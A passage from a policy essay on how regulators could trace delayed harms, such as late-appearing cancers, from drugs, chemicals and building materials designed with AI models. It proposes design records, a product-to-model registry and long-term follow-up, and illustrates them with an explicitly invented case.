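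Under a presidential order from September 2026, the FDA now calls AI "super intelligence", so anyone searching its files in 2040 will need to try both terms.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) briefly discusses drug discovery in its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024), which concludes that AI in discovery can have a low regulatory impact if poor performance "only affects the developer". If the results become part of the evidence for approval, the company should follow the principles for laboratory and animal studies. EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, agrees that regulators have no role where AI does not affect their decisions or the balance of a drug's benefits and risks.

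If a model proposes an effective molecule with a hazard that takes ten years to appear, the harm reaches patients as well as the developer, and nobody can tell that model from a good one at the time of approval. The phrase "only affects the developer" fits a model that proposes useless molecules, because the company loses money and patients never take them.

In January 2026 the EMA and FDA published ten shared principles in *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026). The agencies ask companies to document data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them. These would be useful provenance records, but the principles don't specify how long to keep them. Whether the principles cover discovery is also unclear. The EMA's announcement, reposted in TMF's *EMA and FDA set common principles for AI in medicine development*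 (2026), describes them as applying from "early research" onwards, but the document itself lists only the nonclinical, clinical, manufacturing and post-marketing phases. A lawyer quoted in Al-Faruque's *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (2026) said that companies were already building many of these considerations into their own AI policies.

### Does it matter how a drug was found?

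The EMA and FDA principles start from the rule that regulators authorise drugs based on demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety. On this view, a company has to show that its drug is safe whether the idea came from an AI model, a chemist or chance.

Philosophers of science draw a similar distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, traces it to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. August Kekulé said he discovered the structure of benzene in a dream, but the idea's origin did not matter once chemists had evidence for the structure. Mo accepts the distinction but argues that AI agents make justification harder, because they produce more results than people can check and cannot be held to account for their explanations.

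The regulators' reasoning works well for harms that trials can detect. Suppose 1% of candidate drugs carry a hazard that appears within weeks, and trials catch 90% of such hazards. A drug that passes then has about a 0.1% chance of carrying one. If the model that designed it produced hazardous drugs twice as often, the chance would still be only about 0.2%.

A one-year trial cannot detect a hazard that takes ten years to appear, so passing the trial leaves the chance of such a hazard at 1%, or 2% with the worse model. How the company found the drug is then part of the little evidence available, along with animal studies and experience with similar drugs.

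Regulators could fairly answer that the same is true of molecules designed by people. They have never asked chemists to explain their hunches, and nobody has shown that AI-designed drugs cause more delayed harms than other drugs. Refusing to approve a drug because a model helped design it would be hard to justify. But this answer is less convincing once a harm has appeared, because a regulator with a record of which model each company used would know which other drugs to check first.

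Since 2014, an international guideline has let drug companies use predictions from two different kinds of model based on chemical structure, instead of a laboratory test, to argue to regulators that an impurity is unlikely to cause mutations. Companies submit these predictions, so regulators have a record of this use of AI, but they have no such record when a model helped design the drug itself.

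### Medical devices and consumer products

Medical device manufacturers and American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The FDA can also order a follow-up study of a risky device, normally for up to three years. That would have been long enough to detect the ASR hip's early failures, but it is too short to detect a cancer that starts in the tenth year.

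Device regulators have focused on AI inside the product. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices, and RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes a consultation on devices that use generative AI. A metal hip implant whose shape came from an AI design model would contain no software, so neither the list nor the consultation would cover it.

For ordinary consumer products in the United States, a company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The commission also collects injury records from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. These records are useful for detecting immediate injuries, such as those from exploding batteries or collapsing chairs. They are likely to miss a cancer that develops after years of exposure to a coating on a sofa, because the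 patient is unlikely to go to an emergency department and even less likely to mention the sofa to the staff there.

The EU has similar duties under a product safety law that took effect in December 2024. Neither system asks whether AI chose the coating.

### Industrial chemicals

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk. The EPA generally allows 30 days. The duty applies no matter when the harm appears, so evidence that a chemical causes cancer 20 years after exposure would count.

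PFOA shows how this duty can fail. DuPont had evidence in 1981 that the chemical passed from pregnant workers to their babies, but did not report it. The EPA learned of it only through Robert Bilott's lawsuit. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had withheld this and other information.

A separate rule requires companies to keep records of alleged harm from their chemicals. They must keep employees' health complaints for 30 years, but complaints from customers and neighbours for only five. An investigator looking into a slow-developing disease might therefore find evidence about the factory's workers but none about the people who used the product.

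In the EU, companies must register most chemicals they make or import in quantities of at least one tonne a year. They have to update the registration without undue delay if they learn of new risks, and keep the information behind it for ten years after they last make or supply the chemical. Companies that use a chemical also have to pass new information about its hazards back to their suppliers. This could help connect illnesses that different customers noticed separately.

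EU chemicals law also lets a company submit a model's prediction instead of certain safety tests, which drug law mostly does not allow. The model must be scientifically valid, suit that type of chemical and come with adequate documentation. The European Chemicals Agency may therefore have a record of why a company considered a chemical safe, including which model it relied on, but the agency would not normally know whether another model had proposed the chemical.

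Regulatory testing of the finished product is a much weaker safeguard for industrial chemicals than for drugs. A company introducing a new chemical in the United States must submit the safety data it has, but does not have to complete a standard set of tests first. EPA scientists often estimate toxicity from similar chemicals and computer models. If an AI system designed a chemical and another model predicted it was safe, people might be exposed to it for years before anyone tested that prediction.

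### Building materials

No federal agency in the United States monitors most building materials after installation. Local inspectors check a building during construction and seldom return to see how the concrete has aged. EU manufacturers must act if they learn that a product does not perform as declared, but they may have no contact with the buildings that contain it.

Bridges are an exception. After the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people, Congress ordered national inspection standards. Inspectors now examine most public road bridges at least every two years. If builders used an AI-designed concrete in bridges, inspectors would probably notice cracks, whatever the cause. In a data centre or a house, finding the cracks would depend on the owner.

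Britain had no standing monitor for RAAC, a lightweight concrete that builders used in roofs from the 1950s to the 1990s. In 2018 part of a primary school roof in Kent collapsed when the building was empty. A voluntary scheme that collects safety concerns from engineers issued a warning the next year, but the government did not know which schools contained RAAC. It sent out a questionnaire in 2022 to find out. Over 100 schools had to close buildings or rooms just before the start of term in 2023, and surveyors eventually found RAAC in more than 200 schools. The surveyors could recognise RAAC by sight, but they could not identify a concrete made from an AI model's recipe that way if it looked like ordinary concrete.

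### What counts as an AI incident

AI laws, by contrast, start from the model. Suppose a company launches a drug in 2030 and a patient who took it develops cancer in 2042. An AI system designed the molecule, and a toxicity model wrongly cleared it. Under drug law, the company would have to report the case once someone told it they suspected the drug. Whether anyone would have to report it as an AI incident depends on the law and the model.

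The EU's AI Act exempts systems and models that developers make and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption covers their output and is not limited to universities. A model that drug companies use only to find molecules would probably qualify, but a general chatbot would not, even if a chemist used it for the same task.

Even without the exemption, the Act's "high-risk" rules would not cover most uses of AI in developing, making and monitoring medicines, according to *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

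Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires only the providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 if someone has died. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this law postponed the main high-risk rules. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before then.

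The definition of a serious incident would fit the cancer well. It covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, and it sets no time limit. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts life-threatening illness and chronic disease as serious harm. It also counts misclassification as a malfunction, which could include a toxicity model that classified a carcinogen as safe. The harm can result from a human decision based on the system's output, as when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

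Two problems would remain even if the toxicity model were high-risk. First, the European Commission treats an incident as the cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. In the invented liver case earlier, the probability that the AI contribution caused the injury was about 0.30, so the provider could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. Second, the model might have worked as its developer had promised. If scientists discovered the type of hazard only in 2040, it would be hard to say that a model from 2028 had malfunctioned by missing it.

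Once an incident is known, the Act protects some evidence by requiring the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The European Commission says such alterations include overwriting training data and changing log files. The rule would do little good if the provider had retired the model and deleted its logs ten years before the cancer appeared.

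A separate EU duty covers the most capable general-purpose models and does not depend on the high-risk list. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. If the chemists had used such a model to design the molecule, this duty would come closest to covering the case. But someone would have to tell the developer about the cancer and the design work, which the drug company might consider a trade secret.

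California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would not cover the cancer. It applies to developers of very large models, which leaves out nearly all specialised chemistry models. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. Such incidents include a loss of control or a theft of model weights that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, so even 1,000 cancers caused by a medicine would not qualify.

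New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents, but it is also aimed at catastrophes. Lawmakers in both states were thinking of sudden events obviously connected to a model.

The broadest definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). As quoted by the European Commission, it includes a "series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The definition doesn't require a malfunction, so the cancer would count. But no one is legally required to report incidents under this definition, and the OECD's public monitor collects them from news stories, so the cancer would appear there only if a journalist had already connected it to AI.

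### Proposals for reporting AI harms

Some researchers want a system for AI like the ones that collect reports of side effects. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) examines 11 American reporting systems, covering medicines, aviation, cybersecurity and other fields. It recommends that AI developers be required to report a narrow set of severe events at first, while users could report other problems voluntarily. Starting with a narrow set would keep minor complaints from overwhelming regulators.

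Their examples of severe events are safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Such a system would be poorly suited to slow harms, because somebody must recognise an event before reporting it, and a single cancer twelve years after a drug's launch does not look like an AI failure. Spontaneous reporting already misses many late reactions to drugs that patients know by name. A system for AI would miss more, because patients would also need to know that a model had helped to design the drug.

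A more promising recommendation from Gailmard and colleagues is to report AI incidents through existing systems where possible and let agencies flag relevant reports for one another. A failure of AI in a medical device, for example, would go to the FDA's existing databases, where people who understand the product would see it. For an AI-designed drug, however, the FDA already receives the report, but its staff lack the information they would need to know to flag it.

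### The gap between product and AI regulators

Suppose that by 2042 the FDA has received 40 reports of the same cancer among the drug's users. Its staff could compare them with reports about other drugs, read the original trial results and order the company to run a study. They would not normally have a record of which AI model was used to design the drug, or know that five other companies had also used that model to develop drugs.

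The model's developer might meanwhile have sent the EU's AI Office or California officials safety documents describing how it had tested the model and how it planned to prevent catastrophes. Those officials would not receive the 40 cancer reports, and none of the reporting laws described above requires the developer to list the drugs its model helped to design. In Europe, too, reports about medicines and reports about high-risk AI go to different authorities.

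Product regulators can see the harm and AI regulators can see the model, but neither can see both, so each could do its job properly and still miss the connection.

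## The records and surveillance that would close the gaps

A regulator could trace a harmful drug to the AI model used to develop it if companies recorded what the model did and some authority kept a list of the products it had helped to make. Researchers have proposed many parts of such a system, mostly for other purposes, and laws on gene therapies and animal transplants provide precedents for further parts. The rest can only be inferred from past failures.

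### What the record should contain

Ross King, who built some of the first robots to plan and run their own experiments, gives the fullest list of records to keep. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) asks researchers to record the model's identity and version, the date, the important prompts, the papers and databases the model retrieved, its outputs, the changes people made, the alternatives they rejected and the checks they carried out. He wants the detail to match the importance of the AI's work, so correcting spelling would need much less detail than generating the central hypothesis.

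Many models used in drug discovery don't take prompts. For these, *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) proposes recording the exact input, the settings, the model's uncertainty, the rule that turned its output into a decision, and the action that followed. For a toxicity model, the rule might be to drop any compound with a predicted risk above 30%.

The record should include failures too. *XScientist* (2026) points out that without them, whoever takes over a project has to work out why earlier researchers abandoned the alternatives. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) adds to this list missing measurements and replications that nobody ran. The record should also list any safety test that a team skipped because of a model's prediction. This matters especially for delayed harms, because a skipped test leaves no result for an investigator to find.

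In the table, "inferred" marks elements that come from the cases and not from a published proposal.

| What to keep | Who proposes it | Why an investigator would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | King | A fault in one version may not show up if analysts pool drugs from all versions |
| Exact input, settings and decision rule | *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* | Nobody can repeat BenevolentAI's 2020 search without its knowledge graph |
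| Outputs and rejected alternatives | King | If most candidates had the same hazard, the chemist's choice explains little |
| Human changes | King | Ozinga adapted the AI's concrete recipes before builders used them |
| Checks | King | Investigators could not find Alcoa's test results for the fan disk |
| Tests skipped because of a prediction | Inferred | A prediction can contribute to a harm by removing a safeguard |
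| Link from each product or batch to the record | Inferred | GE had records of two fan disks with the same serial number |
| Retention matched to latency | Inferred | The first DES patients fell ill 15 to 22 years after exposure |
| A custodian that outlives the company | Inferred | Small AI drug companies may close or merge before a harm appears |

The record should also separate what software observed from what a person or model only stated. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that does this in its own notebook, permanently labeling a connection "declared" if only the model asserted it. The paper also cites a survey that found no shared scheme for recording the work of AI agents. Until one exists, a regulator may struggle to compare records from different companies.

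### Keeping it long enough

If the retention period for drug records starts when a company creates them, it may end too early, because years pass before anyone takes the drug. Suppose a drug takes seven years to reach the market, stays on sale for 20 and causes cancer 20 years after use. The last patients would fall ill 47 years after the design work. A 30-year period that started with the design work would have ended 17 years earlier. If it started at the last sale instead, the company would still have to hold the records when those patients fell ill.

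The company may have closed by then. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1394/2007* (2007), which covers gene and cell therapies, requires the data that trace a product and its raw materials to pass to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) if the company goes bankrupt and nobody takes over its licence. The rule does not cover design records, but lawmakers could extend it to them.

American experience with workplace records is less encouraging. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires an employer going out of business to pass its records of workers' exposure to toxic substances to any successor (OSHA 2023). If there was no successor, the employer had to offer the records to NIOSH, a federal research institute, or give it three months' notice before disposing of them (OSHA 1999). In 2011 the government dropped many of the transfers to NIOSH. The Department of Labor said this would save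 significant storage costs and that, according to NIOSH, the records had served no useful research purpose. An archive of AI records could also be discontinued unless staff could search it by product and by model.

Storage should cost little, since a toxicity model with 100 million parameters takes up less than half a gigabyte. Anthropic has promised to preserve model weights, including those of models it uses heavily in-house, and calls this a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping old models available to the public costs more, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. An archive would not have to do that, but it would need staff who could still get a model running decades later, which would probably cost more than storage.

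Companies have a stronger reason than cost to object to keeping these records. Patients' lawyers could use them against a company, whereas a company that has deleted its logs has nothing to hand over. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes how DuPont's toxicologists saw signs of harm from PFAS in rats around 1961, decades before public research caught up. It suggests that AI policymakers could learn from toxic-substance litigation, including from rules that shift the burden of proof.

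One such rule could make a company that failed to keep a required record disprove the AI link. Lawmakers could also offer companies some protection. American law already bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A similar rule could cover what companies tell a safety registry, while leaving their own files open to the courts. But neither measure would stop a cautious team from discussing its doubts by phone, so they only partly answer this objection. Records made under such rules may be complete about the software but reveal less about what people thought.

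### A confidential registry of products and models

When a drug proves harmful, an investigator needs to find the AI model that helped to make it, and then every other product that model helped to make. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) calls the ability to search in both directions traceability. It gives the example of LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers used to train image generators. In 2023 Stanford researchers found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images. They recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible, which required identifying those models first.

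Several proposals would document each model separately. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026), a design for a materials and biomedical research platform, includes a card for each model listing its training data, intended and excluded uses, version history and known limitations. *AI Model Passport* (2025) would automatically collect similar details for AI models used in health care. But *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that model cards and similar documents do not show how one item depends on another.

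A product registry could supply the missing connection. This is an inference from the failures described earlier, not a published plan. When a company applied to sell a drug, it would list each AI model that contributed substantially to the drug, the model's version, the step where it was used, and any test that a prediction had replaced. The company would update the entry if it later used AI to change the manufacturing process, since a process change contaminated valsartan. The entry would also identify who held the full record and include the record's hash, a short code that can be used to detect later changes. For concrete, the supplier could attach the same information to the mix code already on delivery tickets.

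Companies would worry that these records could expose trade secrets. A list of rejected molecules could show competitors what a company was working on, and even the name of a model might reveal its methods. Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, faced a similar problem when they proposed logging every synthetic DNA sequence so that investigators could trace a new biological threat. They suggested encrypting the logs where necessary and allowing searches only in exceptional circumstances, under criteria set in advance. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* proposes signed statements that a computer can check without access to the proprietary details.

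A product registry could use both ideas, and drug regulators already hold confidential manufacturing information, so the objection to a registry is weak. The objection to handing over the full record is stronger, and that record should probably stay with the company or an independent archive until a specific suspicion arises.

Secrecy makes false entries harder to catch. As *K-Dense BYOK* explains, a matching hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since it was created, and it could have been wrong from the start. Inspectors would need to compare a sample of entries with the companies' own files.

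Researchers also have privacy concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that knowing which model was involved in a harm can guide the response, but warns that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research. Limiting the registry to products that reach the market would avoid most of this surveillance, because researchers' abandoned ideas would never enter it.

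Europe may soon have guidance that could recommend such records. According to Ropes & Gray's *Black Boxes, White Coats and Red Tape* (2026), the Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would have the EMA issue guidance on AI throughout a medicine's life, including research before human trials. The guidance could establish a common format for the records, but it would not be binding.

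### Longer follow-up and stored samples

The closest precedent for monitoring people over a lifetime is xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal cells or organs into humans. A virus could pass from the animal to the patient and cause no illness for decades. The FDA guideline therefore recommends monitoring recipients for life and keeping records for 50 years that link each recipient to the source animal. The Federal Register (2016) explains the long retention period by citing hepatitis C, which can have a latency of about 30 years.

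Doctors are also asked to store blood from the patient for 50 years so that laboratories can test it later if needed. They take samples before the transplant, several times in the first two years and then every five years for life. For an AI-designed drug, the equivalent would be blood and urine from some of the trial participants, together with tablets from each year's production. American drug makers generally have to keep reserve samples for only one year after a batch expires.

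The paperwork for animal-to-human transplants is cheap. FDA's *Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* (2025), a filing that estimates the burden on companies and hospitals, puts it at about 60 hours and $3,921 a year nationwide. But this estimate assumes only about four patients a year and excludes equipment and running costs, such as freezers. An ordinary drug may have a million users, and contacting 50,000 of them every year for 20 years, at an assumed $50 per contact, would cost $50 million.

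Doing this for every drug would therefore cost too much to justify. It makes more sense to match the effort to how long harms might take to appear, as the FDA already does with gene therapies. A pill with a new target that people will take for decades would justify long follow-up. A skipped test would strengthen the case, but the use of AI alone would not. For a COVID-19 pill taken for a few days, stored samples and a link to national cancer registers might be enough.

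For a rare cancer, researchers can start with the disease instead of the drug. Rodent studies suggested that GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes and obesity, might cause medullary thyroid cancer. EMA's *Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma Surveillance Study* describes an American registry that counts new cases of this cancer in adults and records which drugs the patients had taken. This avoids the expense of following millions of healthy users, and patients who have changed insurers can still be included. The method works only when researchers already know which disease to look for. A separate study, EMA's *NN2211-8841 Database Linkage Study to Evaluate the Risk of Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma* (2026), covers six related drugs together, much as a search by AI model would group the discoveries that model assisted.

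Privacy is a harder problem here than in the product registry, because researchers must be able to identify the same person decades later. Patients also cannot give informed consent to a test that nobody has invented yet. King raises a similar problem with research data, where broad consent makes the data more useful but can leave people with little control over later uses. A law could limit the use of the samples to investigating harm from the product, but patients would still have to trust future governments to keep that limit.

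### A cancer in 2046, with today's records

Suppose that in 2027 a small company uses one AI model to propose 1,000 molecules for psoriasis and a second, version 3.1 of a licensed toxicity predictor, to screen them. The second model predicts that the body will break the chosen molecule down harmlessly, so the team skips the lab test of what human liver cells turn it into. In fact, people turn a little of each dose into a substance that damages the bladder's DNA. Rats produce hardly any of it, so the animal studies don't detect the problem. A large company buys the drug and sells it from 2034. By 2040 both the small company and the toxicity model's developer have closed. The extra bladder cancers begin about ten years after the first doses.

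Insurance records can miss a delayed harm because people change insurers. Suppose 50,000 Americans started the drug in 2034, and 20 in every 100,000 people like them would normally develop bladder cancer each year. If only 6% are still with the same insurer after ten years, researchers can follow 3,000 of them. At the normal rate, researchers would expect 0.6 cancers a year in this group. They would find 1.5 on average, but could distinguish the excess from chance in only about 19% of years. In this story, Danish researchers notice the excess in 2046 because their national registers have kept track of everyone.

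The Danish study finds a relative risk of 2.5, which would make the drug the probable cause in 60% of the users' cancers. But smoking also causes bladder cancer, people with psoriasis smoke more than average, and prescription registers do not record smoking. The researchers can reduce this problem by comparing users with people who took other psoriasis drugs, but they cannot rule out an effect of smoking or tell which patients would have had cancer anyway.

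Chemists can learn more about the molecule because pharmacies still sell it. They expose human liver cells to it and find the harmful substance. They cannot rule out a contaminant in the 2034 tablets, since the reserve samples no longer exist, but the link between the harm and the molecule's properties now looks fairly strong.

The patents list three chemists, and a paper from 2029 describes the model that proposed the molecule but not the one that screened it. No document explains why the team skipped the liver-cell test or shows that anyone considered it. An investigator cannot tell whether a model wrongly predicted that the molecule was safe, a manager wanted to save money, or somebody forgot. The regulator withdraws the drug and patients can sue the company that sold it, but nobody has a reason to examine the other drugs that version 3.1 of the screening model screened.

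### The same cancer with the proposed records

This time researchers have followed the 50,000 users since 2034, and 40,000 are still in the study. They expect eight bladder cancers a year and find about 20, an excess they would detect in roughly 93% of years. The follow-up would make the cancers much harder to miss, though it would not make them appear any earlier.

Better records can weaken a claim as well as strengthen it. The researchers also asked about smoking at the start, and adjusting for it lowers the RR from 2.5 to 2.2 and the probability that the drug caused a given user's cancer from 60% to about 55%.

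Laboratories test the stored tablets from 2034 and find no contaminant, but they find the harmful substance in old urine samples from trial participants who took the drug and not in samples from those who took the placebo. Failing to find the substance would have proved little if it had broken down in the freezer. If the substance leaves a distinctive pattern of mutations, as aristolochic acid does, doctors can look for that pattern in tumours to identify individual victims. Otherwise, the best estimate is a 55% chance that the drug caused a typical patient's tumour.

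Investigators use the registry to find the archived design record. The record contains version 3.1 of the model, the structure that the chemists entered, the prediction of low risk, and a note cancelling the liver-cell test because of that prediction. Investigators rerun the model and get the same prediction. They now know that the model was wrong and that the team relied on it.

They still cannot know what the team would have done without the prediction, but the company's other projects provide a rough guide. Suppose these suggest a 90% chance that the team would have run the test, a 90% chance that the methods of 2027 would have found the substance, and an 80% chance that the team would then have dropped the molecule. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 0.65 for the AI link. Multiplying that by 0.55 for the product link and 0.9 for the property link gives about 0.32 for the whole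 chain, so an individual patient still could not show that the AI contribution had probably caused the cancer.

The larger benefit goes to other patients. The registry lists 14 drugs that version 3.1 screened, and for four of them the company skipped the same liver-cell test. Laboratories can run the test on all four within weeks. One of the four drugs, on sale since 2041, produces a similar substance. If it causes cancers that also take ten years to appear, the first would not appear until 2051, so neither side-effect reports nor a patient registry could show an excess before then. The regulator can act in 2047, but without proof that the second drug harms anyone.

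### When the search raises a false alarm

That second decision could be a mistake. A substance that damages DNA in a laboratory may do no harm at the dose people take, and patients who lose a useful drug can get worse, as some did after Bendectin left the market.

Announcing that a model was faulty could also create misleading evidence against every drug on its list. An FDA warning about GLP-1 drugs may have had this effect. *GLP-1 RAs Tied to Higher Thyroid Cancer Risk* reports that people who started one had 1.85 times the usual rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in the first year (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.08), but that the association was short-term. A new tumour would rarely grow large enough to notice so quickly. In Mayo Clinic's *GLP-1RA and thyroid cancer*, one of the researchers, David Toro Tobon, suggests that the warning led doctors to examine more thyroids and find cancers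 that were already there.

Investigators can guard against this by naming the disease and the expected delay before they search, and by comparing patients whom doctors examine equally often. They can also test the compounds in a laboratory before publishing any list, as in the invented case. These precautions work best when the model's fault is specific. If investigators know only that a model is "unreliable", a search across its products will turn up many coincidences, and the objection holds.

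### Why keep special records for AI?

The most basic objection is that monitoring a product protects patients regardless of what designed it. In the invented case, doctors and researchers found the cancers without knowing about the model, and the model's role did not affect the regulator's decision to withdraw the drug. Epstein and Niazi, in their article for the Petrie-Flom Center, argue that regulators should ask for whatever evidence would resolve the remaining uncertainty about a drug. But they also want reviewers to see the training data, assumptions and failure modes of any model that a company uses to support approval.

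The objection is right about the drug that caused the cancers, because knowing about the model did nothing for that drug's users. It did help the people taking the second drug, whom ordinary monitoring could not have warned for another four years. King calls this kind of shared fault the "industrialisation of error". A chemist's bad habit can also spread, through textbooks and former students, but it leaves no list of the molecules it affected, whereas software can easily produce one.

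This reasoning applies to any shared tool, including physics-based simulations. A registry that covered them all would also avoid arguments about whether a drug like zasocitinib counts as AI-designed. The objection is therefore a good argument against requiring extra trials or warning labels just because AI was used, but not against recording which tools were used and which tests they replaced. The usefulness of that record would depend on how often one model's error reaches several products, which nobody has measured yet.
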